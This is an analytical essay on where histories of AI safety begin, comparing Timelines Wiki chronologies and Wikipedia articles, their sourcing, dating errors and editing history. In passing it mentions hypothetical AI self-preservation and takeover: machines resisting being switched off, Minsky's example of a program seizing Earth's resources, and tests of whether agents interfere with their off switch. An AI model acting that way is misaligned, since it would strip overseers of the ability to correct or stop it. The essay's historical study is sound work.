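# Where histories of AI safety begin: timelines, Wikipedia articles and their starting points

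## What these pages are, and what a first entry does

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over very capable systems. AI alignment is the part of the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and much of the writing on AI safety is about whether advanced AI poses one.

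Histories of the field start in different places. Some start with Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science and wrote in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician and a wartime codebreaking colleague of Turing's, gave the field the idea of an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow once a machine could design better machines. The singularitarians were a later movement, organised online around 2000, that wanted to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial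 Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

Many readers first meet these names in a dated table or in an encyclopedia article. The tables here come from two pages of Timelines Wiki, a site of chronologies on many subjects that Issa Rice began in 2017 with support from Vipul Naik. The pages are *Timeline of AI safety* and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Both open with a short "big picture" table that divides the past into periods, followed by highlights for each year since 2013 and a sortable full timeline with columns for the year, date, type of event and details. The MIRI page also suggests questions that readers could use it to answer, such as how the institute's stated mission changed over the years.

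The encyclopedia articles are Wikipedia's pages on AI alignment, AI safety and existential risk from artificial intelligence. Almost anyone can edit them. Each has a public talk page where editors argue about the content under a shared set of rules.

### Who decides what goes in

The central rule, neutral point of view, requires editors to represent the published views on a subject fairly, without taking a side. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would not want to preserve themselves unless somebody programmed them to, but many other researchers expect such machines to resist being switched off. An editor may report both positions and name who holds them, but may not add that LeCun is right.

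Wikipedia's rule of due weight gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so an article on the Earth does not give half its length to the view that it is flat. Another guideline covers fringe theories, meaning ideas without broad support among scholars in their field. As an editor quoted it in *Archive 46* of Wikipedia's neutral point of view talk page, such an idea must not get undue weight in an article about a mainstream one. Fuller treatment belongs in a separate article, provided the idea has attracted enough outside attention to merit one. The same editor complained that a literal reading of the policy on proportion would support deleting every article on a fringe theory. Editors cannot measure proportion exactly, and much of the argument over AI risk on Wikipedia has been about whether it counts as a fringe idea or a mainstream one.

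A reliable source is a published source with editorial control, such as a newspaper, an academic journal or a university press book. Wikipedia restricts the use of forum posts and other self-published work. This restriction matters more for AI safety than for most fields, because the singularitarians wrote so much on mailing lists and personal websites. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has a row for the first email on SL4, one of those mailing lists, on 6 February 2000. A Wikipedia editor who wanted to include that email would normally need a book or article that mentions it.

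Wikipedia forbids original synthesis, which means combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose one book reports that Wiener warned about machine purposes in 1960, and another that Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI in 2001. An editor who combines these into "Yudkowsky took up Wiener's warning" has made a historical claim that neither book supports.

The two remaining rules concern editors' conduct. An editor has a conflict of interest when writing about themselves, their employer or their close associates. A MIRI employee who wants to change the article about MIRI should disclose the job and propose the change on the talk page. Canvassing means recruiting sympathetic people to a discussion to sway the outcome. If editors are debating whether to delete an article on AI risk, someone may post a neutral notice on a relevant Wikipedia noticeboard, but asking readers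 of an AI safety forum to save the article would be canvassing.

These rules probably push a Wikipedia history towards beginnings that books and journals already describe. They can also keep out true statements. In *Wikipedia Policies and Guidelines*, Beutler Ink tells companies that editors may exclude even accurate material about them if it does not meet the site's standards of neutrality and notability. Beutler Ink sells advice on the subject, but the point is sound, and it applies equally to material about a mailing list.

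Timelines Wiki instead uses inclusion criteria stated by a timeline's author. *Timeline of AI safety* describes its criteria as "a partial list of thoughts", one of which is to cover important fiction and speculation from before 2000 as fully as possible. It can therefore include a seventeenth-century legend because its compilers judged the legend important, whether or not a published historian has.

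### Annals, chronicle and narrative

A table of dates has no narrator, so it can seem like raw material for a history that someone else might write. "The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality", a 1980 essay by the American historian Hayden White, compares three ways of recording the past. Annals, White wrote, list events in order of date and have no narrative component. A chronicle seems to aim at a story but typically fails to complete one, and breaks off in the chronicler's own present with matters unresolved. A historical narrative has a plot, with a beginning, a middle and an end.

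White's example of annals came from the abbey of St. Gall, in what is now Switzerland. Under the year 709 the monks recorded a hard winter and the death of a duke. Under 710 they recorded a poor harvest, and under 711 nothing. No entry explains any other. (In 711 a Muslim army crossed into Spain, which later historians have found very much worth recording. The historian Marilyn Robinson Waldman put the year into the title of a reply to White.)

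White argued that the historian, not the events, supplies the plot, and does so for a moral purpose. Following Hegel, White linked the growth of historical narrative to the rise of systems of law and the conflicts they create. A historian who wants events to have a moral has to claim some authority for the account, arrange the events into a plot and give them an ending, although the events themselves went on. The same reasoning applies to beginnings. Something always happened earlier, so anyone who writes "it began with" has chosen where to start.

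The Timelines Wiki pages look like annals, but by these definitions they are not, because their entries draw on knowledge of what happened later. The monk who recorded the hard winter of 709 had no idea what would follow from it. *Timeline of AI safety*, in its entry for an article Wiener published in 1960, mentions people who saw the article's relevance in 2013 and 2016. Its "big picture" table has something close to a plot, running from a time of fiction only, through scientific speculation and the "birth" of organisations, to "mainstreaming" and then an explosion of public attention. The commentary is more open still on the MIRI page, which calls one change of strategy in September 2000 "a pivotal moment". Both pages end in the present with nothing settled, so "chronicle" is probably the best of White's words for them.

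It also fits much of Wikipedia's account of AI safety. Nearly every paragraph of the history opens with a date, and the sequence runs from 1988 to September 2026 with few sentences connecting one event to the next, so it reads much like a timeline.

White's categories are less clear-cut than the essay makes them, however, even for the abbey's own annals. Halsted (2023), in *The Greater Annals of St. Gall*, found the work of at least thirty-three scribes in the original manuscript and concluded that the entries "fade in and out of narrativity". The entries from 888 to 955 tell a story, following the invading Hungarians up to their final defeat, but those from 955 to 1024 are chaotic. The change comes where a single handwriting gives way to many. This suggests, though Halsted does not put it quite this way, that a list is more likely to have a plot when one person compiled it, so it is worth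 asking who wrote which parts of a wiki page.

Halsted's annals also show how hard it is to interpret a gap. Historians traditionally date the election of Henry the Fowler, the first Saxon king of East Francia, to 919, but the entry for that year covers a regional war, and Henry does not appear until 925. The historian Johannes Fried took this gap as evidence that regions outside Saxony were slow to accept Henry's authority. But Halsted points out that the scribe, who was writing around 955, may not have known the date. *Timeline of AI safety* has a similar gap. It goes from Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game, now called the Turing test, to 1960, leaving out his 1951 prediction that machines would take control. The compilers may have judged the prediction unimportant or overlooked it, and the table alone doesn't show which.

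Some gaps do look deliberate. In the Annals of Quedlinburg, from a Saxon abbey with close ties to Henry's dynasty, every year from 873 to 910 is listed with no story beside it. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Making the Past* describes the effect as a visual desert, following a run of natural disasters. The last Carolingian ruler dies in 911, and the entry for 913 records the death of Henry's father and the birth of Henry's son, the future emperor Otto the Great. The empty years make the new family's arrival look like the start of an age. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has a milder version. Its full timeline opens with Yudkowsky's birth on 11 September 1979, and the next entry is in November 1996, when Yudkowsky wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Brian and Sabine Atkins have no birth rows and first appear as founders in July 2000. The compilers may only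 have been following the habit of biographical tables, but the page still starts the organisation's history as the life of one of its three founders.

### What the first row does

The first entry in a list serves as a sample of the subject, because the reader has nothing yet to compare it with. *Timeline of AI safety* begins with the Golem of Chełm, a clay servant in a Jewish legend that the timeline dates to 1630–1650. Golems carry out their orders literally. This one grew huge and uncooperative, and in one version the rabbi who made it had to trick it into shutting down, and it then collapsed and crushed him. A reader who starts here will think of AI safety as a very old worry about powerful servants that has recently taken a new form with computers.

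Wikipedia's article on existential risk begins its history with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. That makes the subject a rivalry between humanity and a successor. The article on alignment begins with Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, which presents the subject as a technical problem first stated by a mathematician. The AI safety article also starts with Wiener, but with a 1949 remark about machines that learn. It introduces the remark by dating serious discussion of AI risk to the start of the computer age, and the word "serious" excludes the golem and probably Butler too.

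Some of these pages start at different points because they cover different subjects. A history of MIRI would have little reason to start with a golem, and alignment is a narrower subject than AI safety. But *Timeline of AI safety* and Wikipedia's article on AI safety cover the same field under the same name, and their starting points are about three hundred years apart.

White's argument is about form, and he does not measure how many readers take a first row for an origin. Someone who arrives to check the size of a 2017 grant will probably never see the golem. Readers who stop at the "big picture" summary table of *Timeline of AI safety* won't see it either, and the first person named there is Good. Turing and Wiener are missing from that table, although both have rows further down. On Wikipedia, the opening paragraphs are mostly about the present debate, so the first people they mention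 are living researchers.

The table below lists both kinds of first entry. The copy of *Timeline of AI safety* is from May 2026, the copy of the MIRI timeline is from January 2026, and the copies of the Wikipedia articles are from late 2026.

| Page | Where its history begins | First person named in its summary ("big picture" table or opening paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|
| *Timeline of AI safety* | The Golem of Chełm, 1630–1650 | I. J. Good |
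| *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* | Birth of Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1979 | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Wikipedia, "AI alignment" | Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Wikipedia, "AI safety" | Norbert Wiener, 1949 | Andrew Ng |
| Wikipedia, "Existential risk from artificial intelligence" | Samuel Butler, 1863 | Yann LeCun |

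## How the Timelines Wiki chronologies are built, and where their entries come from

Issa Rice wrote the first version of the MIRI timeline in June 2017 and the first version of the AI safety timeline that July. Vipul Naik later expanded the AI safety timeline considerably, and Sebastian Sanchez added graphs to it. Naik has paid for some of the wiki's timelines as contract work, and both pages link to details of their funding. Rice works on a local copy and uploads in batches, so the wiki's revision history shows the changes only in bulk. To see how a row developed, a reader has to use the separate change logs that both pages link to.

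Both compilers are close to their subject. A note at the foot of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes Naik on "the work I did with Luke", presumably Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015. Naik doubted that MIRI would still sponsor such work, because its research had become narrowly mathematical. *Timeline of AI safety* has a row for AI Watch, Rice's own database of the field's people and organisations. The MIRI timeline also has a row for its own circulation on 14 July 2017, with the event type "Outside review". These connections probably affected which events the compilers thought worth including, though they don't make the entries wrong.

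### What gets a row

*Timeline of AI safety* uses only two event types for rows before 2000, "Fictional portrayal" and "Publication". Later rows add organisations, conferences, funding, opinions and projects, along with a few labels created for particular events, such as "Drama" for the days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then agreed to take him back.

The types follow from the compilers' criteria. For the years before 2000, they tried to include important fiction and scientific speculation "as comprehensively as possible". From 2000 onward, they were more selective, preferring commentary that was notable or changed the conversation about AI safety "in specific communities". They also tried to include a row for the launch of every AI safety organisation, and included most of the AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that began funding the field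 in 2015.

These criteria would produce a long prehistory of books and stories, followed by a history of organisations and money, almost regardless of what had happened in the world. The timeline has 23 rows for 1630 to 1999, 26 for 2000 to 2012, and 28 for 2022 alone. The 1950s have one row, for Turing's 1950 paper. Five rows cover twelve days in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX brought down a large AI safety funder.

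At least one reader has treated the number of rows as a measure of progress in the field. In December 2017, Evan Sandhoefner posted a screenshot of the timeline up to 2002, then about a fifth of the page, to show how fast progress on AI safety was accelerating. Progress may well have been accelerating, but the screenshot is weak evidence of it because the compilers used different rules for the early and later years, and recent events are much easier to find.

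The effect is clearest in funding. The timeline has sixty rows of the type "Funding", dated from July 2015 to 15 November 2022, but donors gave both before and after that period. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations to the Singularity Institute, and the compilers' summary names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, as key funders of the field's early years. Those gifts have rows in the MIRI timeline but not in this one. Open Philanthropy's grants were easy to add because the foundation publishes them, though the compilers warn that they may not have caught up with recent ones.

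Coverage of every kind becomes sparse after 2023. The year 2024 has five rows, none later than May, so the European Union's AI Act, which came into force that August, is missing. The last event is an interview from 28 May 2025, although the copy dates from a year later. The yearly highlights stop at 2023. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has carried a banner warning that its focused coverage ends in November 2021.

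The phrase "in specific communities" is also important, because in practice the timeline covers AI safety as LessWrong's readers would recognise it. Many of the later rows describe a public event and then how people reacted to it on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The row for President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, also covers two posts there by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The timeline has no row for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models, although few AI papers of that decade caused more argument.

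### The twenty-three rows before 2000

More of the prehistory comes from Muehlhauser than from anyone else. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser posted a timeline of early ideas about AI risk on LessWrong on 31 March 2012, about four months after becoming head of the Singularity Institute. The timeline stops at 1993 and covers new ideas and arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe. Muehlhauser deliberately left out work that concerned only whether AI was possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, or when it would arrive.

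A LessWrong wiki article, *History of AI risk thought*, later condensed Muehlhauser's series. The article begins with Samuel Butler in 1863 and then turns to science fiction. The table below sorts the 23 rows, nine of which are fiction, by the sources their footnotes lead to.

| Source in the footnotes | Rows |
|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline | Samuel Butler (1863); John von Neumann (1948); the novel *Colossus* (1966); Cecil Maxwell (1966); Julius Lukasiewicz (1974); the novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) |
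| Muehlhauser's posts of 2013 | Alan Turing (1950), with a second source; Edward Fredkin (1979); Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998); Blay Whitby (1996) |
| *History of AI risk thought* | Vernor Vinge (1993) |
| Other sources | *Frankenstein* (1818); Norbert Wiener (1960); I. J. Good (1965–66); Mitchell Waldrop (1987) |
| No footnote | The Golem of Chełm (1630–1650); *R.U.R.* (1920); Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics (1942); "With Folded Hands" (1947); *The Terminator* (1984); Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985); Ray Kurzweil (1999) |

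Sixteen rows have footnotes, and twelve of those trace back to Muehlhauser, directly or through the wiki article. Only five rows cite a source independent of the institute and its head. The rows for Good and Waldrop cite the original texts. Wiener's row cites the original article and a 2016 defence of AI risk research by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, as well as a LessWrong post. The row for *Frankenstein* cites a newspaper article by the roboticist Alan Winfield, among other sources, and Turing's row cites a teaching page on the Turing test as well as Muehlhauser's post. Most of the rows without footnotes are for famous works, whose existence hardly needs a citation.

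The compilers took the selection of these events from Muehlhauser, but the events themselves can be verified independently. Butler, for example, did publish "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863. Maxwell's *Other Worlds than Ours* argued that nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that had already done so. It is in the timeline because Muehlhauser thought in 2012 that it resembled the concerns of that time. Nothing in the row suggests that anyone who later worked on AI safety learned the idea from Maxwell.

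The row for Fredkin, a computer scientist, draws on quotations from Pamela McCorduck's 1979 book *Machines Who Think*, in which he talked about the difficulty of controlling machines smarter than people. Miles Brundage, who later wrote a guide to careers in AI policy, pointed Muehlhauser to the quotations in 2013. Muehlhauser posted them on LessWrong, where the timeline's compilers found them. The compilers are most open about this kind of lineage in the rows for Whitby and for Moravec's two books, where they mention that a 2013 MIRI post had listed each book as earlier work.

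The compilers can be careful about influence when a source discusses it. In the row for Richard Posner, a legal scholar who discussed dangers from AI in a 2004 book, they quote Muehlhauser's judgement that Posner's analysis "appears to be intellectually independent" of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A similar remark on Maxwell or Lukasiewicz would have been useful.

Muehlhauser defended the list in the comments on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, after a reader doubted that finding out who first had each idea would help anyone decide what to do. He said a fuller history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and give a better idea of how often people reach the same conclusions independently. He also credited assistants with most of the time spent on the posts. A companion piece in the series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, subtitled "Humanity's Efforts So Far", had the opposite effect on some readers, one of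 whom complained that it treated Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson like figures in a school history textbook.

The stated aim seems sincere, and a list of many names does make each person on it look less like a lone prophet. But the list also suited the institute, because few academics took its worries seriously in 2012, and predecessors going back to 1863 made those worries look older and more widely shared. A reader who finds the list in a wiki table, with Muehlhauser's name only in the footnotes, will probably not realise that the head of one of the organisations in this history compiled much of it.

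The prehistory is also less complete than the inclusion rule suggests. *Timeline of AI safety* has no rows for two John W. Campbell stories named in *History of AI risk thought*, "The Last Evolution" (1932) and "The Machine" (1935). It also omits *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), whose computer, HAL 9000, kills most of a spaceship's crew and is probably the best-known disobedient machine in fiction after the Terminator. *The Matrix* (1999) is missing too, but it is on the compilers' to-do list.

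### The five periods and the rows beneath them

The "big picture" table divides the past at 1950, 2000, 2013 and late 2022. The rows below it support some of these divisions better than others.

The first period, up to 1950, has the heading "Fictional portrayals only", but two of its seven rows are not fiction. These are Butler's article and a 1948 work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that above a certain level of complexity a machine could build others more advanced than itself. The fuller description beside the heading, that most discussion took the form of fiction, is more accurate.

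The heading for 1950 to 2000 is scientific speculation alongside fiction, and the summary names Good, Vinge and Bill Joy. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the idea of a technological singularity in 1993. Joy, a computer scientist, published an anxious article about future technologies in *Wired* in April 2000, at the very end of the period. The compilers do not explain why they left out Turing and Wiener. Good and Vinge both wrote about machines that rapidly surpass people, which was also the Singularity Institute's founding interest, so the summary leads smoothly from them to the institute's founding in July 2000. Including Wiener would have meant also covering the worry that machines might pursue the wrong purpose, whether or not they improve themselves.

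The division at 2000 marks a real change, when people began founding organisations to work on the problem. The division at 2013 is harder to see in the timeline's rows. The summary describes a "separation from transhumanism", the movement for improving human beings through technology, and cites the Singularity Institute's change of name and the sale of its "Singularity" brand. These events have no rows in the AI safety timeline but do have rows in the MIRI timeline, dated December 2012 and January 2013, so this division in the field's history partly reflects the history of one institute.

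Some changes that a historian of the field would want to trace do not fit in a single row of a timeline. The compilers' list of what is missing includes the gradual shift from the name "friendly AI" to "AI safety" and "AI alignment", which they call "kind of hard to pin down as an event". They also ask when the different approaches to alignment first appeared.

### How the MIRI page changed

An older version of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, with footnotes up to September 2024, is mostly a list of dated facts, each stated in a sentence or two. In a newer version, with data up to November 2024, many of the same rows also explain why the event mattered, usually without an extra footnote, so the list reads more like a story. The new sentences read like the output of a language model, though the page has no note about who or what wrote them.

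Some additions are only padding. The older version gives 14 September 2000 as the date of the first archived copy of the institute's website. In the newer version, this becomes the "launch" of the website and the institute's formal entry into public debate about AI safety, which an archived copy cannot establish. The row on the timeline's own circulation in July 2017 now also includes praise for the timeline for "offering insights into the development of AI safety as a field".

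Other changes removed information unfavourable to MIRI. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The older version says the post explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. The newer version describes criticisms of the institute's speculative approach but does not mention the recommendation. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it wrote of "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. The older version quotes those words, while the newer one says the grant "acknowledges MIRI's contributions to AI safety" and expresses "differing views" on technical approaches.

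The newer text is also biased the other way. For events from 2021 onward, it repeatedly adds that a project attracted little interest or that a publication had no wider effect. It says some saw the 2023 change of leadership as a response to "stagnation". The older version's source for that row is MIRI's own announcement of its new leaders, which seems unlikely to contain that view. Praise for the early years and disappointment with the recent ones make a neat story of rise and decline, the kind of plot that Hayden White thought historians supply.

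The rewriting also introduced mistakes that the newer page's own rows contradict:

- The summary has Yudkowsky founding the blog Overcoming Bias. The row for November 2006 has Robin Hanson launching it, and so does *Timeline of AI safety*.
- The summary has the institute changing its name in 2012. The row for the change is dated 30 January 2013.
- The highlights for 2015 have MIRI co-organising a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. According to the row, the Future of Life Institute organised it and several MIRI staff attended.

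The error about who founded Overcoming Bias arose when someone expanded an older summary and named the wrong person as founder. The older summary said only that the blog "is created", in a sentence that went on to Yudkowsky's writings. The rows agree that Hanson was the founder, with a footnote to the biography on his own blog. According to the blog's "About" page, as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, three new co-bloggers joined in 2012 because Hanson wanted to cut back. This is consistent with Hanson having started the blog six years earlier, but does not prove it.

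The rewrite also added months to several events that previously had only a year. The older version dates the start of the institute's interview series to 2007 and its first summer intern programme to 2008. The newer version gives August 2007 and June 2008, without showing where the months came from. It omits twelve of the older version's rows for April to December 2013, including one that recorded a strategy meeting between MIRI, Karnofsky, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

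### How far to trust the dates

For well-known events, the dates in *Timeline of AI safety* are mostly right. They are correct for the publication of "Runaround" (March 1942), the Asimov story that introduced the Three Laws, as well as OpenAI's release of GPT-4 (14 March 2023) and the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (1 and 2 November 2023).

The timeline has the wrong date for AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments that test, for example, whether a learning program will interfere with its own off switch. The listed release date is 5 March 2017, but Jan Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind posted the paper that November. A reader who used the timeline to put that year's research in order would place the paper too early.

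The MIRI page is weakest after 2021, when its focused coverage ends. Both versions date Paul Christiano's essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" to 19 June 2023, but he published it in June 2022, two weeks after the Yudkowsky essay it answers. MIRI's call for help with its Visible Thoughts Project, an attempt to train language models to show their reasoning, has two rows, dated 29 November 2021 and 25 April 2022. The footnote to the second row gives the date as April 2023. The newer version presents that row, apparently a duplicate, as a republication of the call.

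The older parts of the same page are much better, and are the best evidence of the project's value. When Rice could not find a date, the row has a range or a question mark, and the footnote often explains the search. For The Uncertain Future, a forecasting website from MIRI, the footnotes give the first archived copy, the earliest copy in Google's cache and the range of dates in which a search found nothing. Several dates in the career of Amy Willey Labenz, a staff member, come from personal communication with Labenz, which the footnote also dates. Few histories of a small nonprofit are this detailed. The to-do list also openly records gaps. One item reads "who is Tyler Emerson?", although Emerson's five years as executive director are one of the page's main periods.

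The compilers also included critics. *Timeline of AI safety* has rows for Mark Zuckerberg calling doomsday talk irresponsible, for the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputing Bostrom's survey of experts, and for a website by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope arguing that AI will probably be easy to control. The MIRI page includes the theft of $118,803 from the institute, discovered in 2009. The AI safety timeline's 23 rows from before 2000 include no sceptics, so its prehistory consists of people who imagined powerful machines.

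The statistics at the bottom of the AI safety page need more caution than the timeline's rows. One table shows mentions of "friendly artificial intelligence" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, rising from 463 in 1980 to 29,200 in 2020. But Yudkowsky, whose term it is, was only a baby in 1980. The table lists its search terms without quotation marks, so the search probably counted any document containing those three words, including papers on user-friendly software. The table therefore reflects the growth of academic publishing and is little help in dating the start of AI safety.

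### From one wiki to another

Newer reference sites cover the same ground with the help of language models. One is Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written site from 2025–26. The data behind its page *The MIRI Era (2000-2015)* include a quality score of 31 and a summary labelled "llmSummary", which describes the page as a comprehensive chronology with "minimal novel analysis".

The page starts organised AI safety research with the Singularity Institute in 2000, as *Timeline of AI safety* does, and follows it through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mainstream recognition. The timeline's middle periods follow roughly the same path, but this does not prove copying. The only external link in the page's data goes to LessWrong's collection of posts about MIRI, and anyone starting there could have arrived at the same story. Either way, the agreement between the two sites is not independent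 confirmation that the field began in 2000, because both rely heavily on what the institute and people close to it wrote about themselves.

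## How Wikipedia's articles tell the beginning, and who wrote them

Wikipedia's articles differ in which early writers they include. The article on AI alignment quotes Norbert Wiener, the article on existential risk from AI quotes I. J. Good at length, and each leaves out the writer the other quotes. Neither names Eliezer Yudkowsky in its main text, though both cite work he wrote or co-wrote. The table below compares the two articles as they stood in late 2026.

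| Person or organisation | "AI alignment" | "Existential risk from artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler | Only inside a quotation from Turing | Opens the history (1863) |
| Alan Turing | In a list of computer scientists who have warned about AI | Second writer in the history (1951) |
| Norbert Wiener | First statement of the problem (1960), and in the same list | Not mentioned |
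| I. J. Good | Not mentioned | Third writer in the history (1965) |
| Marvin Minsky | In the same list | One sentence in the history |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-author of one reference and of a book under "See also" | Author of a source with three citations |
| MIRI | Publisher of that one reference | In a list of institutions near the end |

### Wiener in one article, Good in another

The alignment article contains very little history. It first explains how programmers give a system an objective. It then quotes a shortened version of Wiener's 1960 sentence about machine purposes, introduces it as a description of the AI alignment problem (a name nobody used in 1960), and returns to the present.

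Turing and Minsky appear much further down, in a list of sixteen computer scientists who have pointed out the risks of misaligned AI. The list is in no obvious order. Turing, who died in 1954, appears between Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two leading figures in modern neural networks. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is included for suggesting that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

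MIRI's ideas appear in this article more than its name does. The article covers corrigibility, which means that a system allows people to switch it off or modify it. MIRI researchers helped introduce this as a research problem in 2015. The article also covers embedded agency, MIRI's term for the problems of an agent that is part of the world it acts on, but cites a 2018 literature review by three researchers outside the institute. Another sentence raises the possibility that AI should follow the preferences programmers would have if they knew more. The words "would have" link to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, but readers who don't click the link won't learn that the idea has a name or an author.

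The existential risk article gives a chronological history. After Butler, it mentions killer robots in 1920s science fiction, then Turing and Good. It says Minsky and Good occasionally worried about a superintelligence seizing control but did not call for action. Next come Bill Joy's essay in 2000 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, with nothing in between. The singularitarians did most of their early work in those fourteen years, including founding the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. A reader who knew only this account would think almost nobody had worked on the problem between Joy and Bostrom.

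The same article also lists Turing among people who have endorsed the view that AI poses an existential risk and that the risk "needs much more attention than it currently gets". He cannot have had an opinion on how much attention the subject gets now. The footnote supports only the weaker claim that he was a precursor of this view. It quotes his 1951 prediction about machines taking control, and a radio talk from the same year in which he said the new danger could give people anxiety.

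Earlier versions of the history opened with Good. By May 2023, the history in Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, as the article was then titled, opened with Butler and went on to Turing in nearly the same words as today. This moved the starting point back about a century. One copy of the article has an editor's warning from May 2018 that it reads like a personal essay or an original argument.

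Two insider histories, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* and the LessWrong wiki's *History of AI risk thought*, had already started with Butler. Wikipedia's editors may have followed them, but they could also have found Butler through Turing, whose 1951 prediction refers to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser's timeline records that Butler recommended giving up machine technology altogether. Wikipedia quotes only his prediction that machines would hold supremacy, so its history notes that Minsky and Good made no call to action without mentioning that Butler had.

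The AI safety article jumps from Wiener's 1949 remark to 1988, when the philosopher Blay Whitby argued in a book that AI should be developed in an ethical and socially responsible way. It skips Good's 1965 paper.

### Who supplied the ancestors

The older figures appear in the alignment article largely through the work of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Wiener quotation has two sources, Wiener's own article and Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which the alignment article cites seventeen times, more than any other work. The Minsky example comes from the AI textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. Judea Pearl, another of the sixteen computer scientists, is in the list for writing that *Human Compatible* had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns".

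The name of the field may also come from Russell. In May 2023 the account Jamesks asked on Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment* where the word "alignment" came from, and complained that most of the ideas in the article were older than the word. The account Ain92 replied that it was short for "value alignment", which Russell had coined by November 2014, but the article still has no explanation of its title.

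*Timeline of AI safety* relies on Muehlhauser for its early rows in much the same way. On Wikipedia, relying on Russell has a practical advantage. An editor who decided independently that Wiener had described the alignment problem would risk breaking the rule against original synthesis, but Russell had already made the connection in a book that editors could cite. However, the resulting history has the precursors Russell chose, and he describes the problem as machines pursuing badly specified objectives, an account that Wiener fits better than Good does.

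Insiders hosted some of the texts that the existential risk article links to. Good's paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, an academic series, and the article links to two free copies. One is on Common Sense Atheism, a blog that Muehlhauser ran before leading the Singularity Institute. The other is on Accelerating Future, the website of Michael Anissimov, who was the institute's media director. The links suggest that singularitarians did much to keep the paper in circulation.

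The source for Butler is weaker. It is a 1975 literary journal article about Butler's machines and the argument from design, which holds that the order in nature is evidence of a designer. The article may well support the quotation, but it is unlikely to support the description of Butler as one of the first authors to worry about existential risk, because Bostrom did not introduce that term until 2002. The editors probably took the description from elsewhere or supplied it themselves.

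### How a researcher rewrote the alignment article

In early 2020 the article was about the "AI control problem", or how to build a superintelligent system that would not harm its creators. That April the account WeyerStudentOfAgrippa posted an outline for an update. Its aims included reducing the emphasis on superintelligence and broadening the subject to AI in general. The outline also included the item "fit in Paul Christiano somehow", referring to an alignment researcher then at OpenAI.

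On 17 August 2020 the Wikipedia editor SoerenMind proposed a separate article called "AI Alignment". SoerenMind had worked in four AI safety labs and wanted the article to be more technical than the existing ones and less focused on superintelligence. SoerenMind also explained that researchers no longer used "control" to include alignment, since a system could be aligned without being controlled, or controlled without being aligned. The proposal ended by disclosing that SoerenMind belonged to a machine learning group at Oxford and had past connections with academic AI safety groups that might have views on the topic.

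The other editors welcomed the offer. The user Rolf H Nelson wrote that Wikipedia encourages contributions from experts who do not cite themselves and have no financial conflict of interest, and that studying a subject professionally is not itself a conflict. The user Johncdraper also approved, but warned that citations might be a problem, because journals and books had published little on AI alignment, and conference papers, forum papers and preprints might not be enough to support a new article.

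SoerenMind returned to this problem in October and asked whether the others would accept uncontroversial self-published work from DeepMind's safety team "and possibly OpenAI/MIRI". SoerenMind's example was a review of AI safety research that DeepMind's team had posted on Medium, a blogging site. Nobody answered in that discussion, but the article now cites the review four times.

In January 2021 SoerenMind posted drafts of new sections on alignment and on limiting what AI systems can do. SoerenMind said the references were mostly "canonical, well-known, and uncontroversial in the field" and asked the regular editors to check that judgement. WeyerStudentOfAgrippa thought the draft looked fine on a quick reading. Rolf H Nelson had nothing more to remove but wanted to add or restore views from outside the AI control community, such as the common reaction that people could just unplug a dangerous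 machine.

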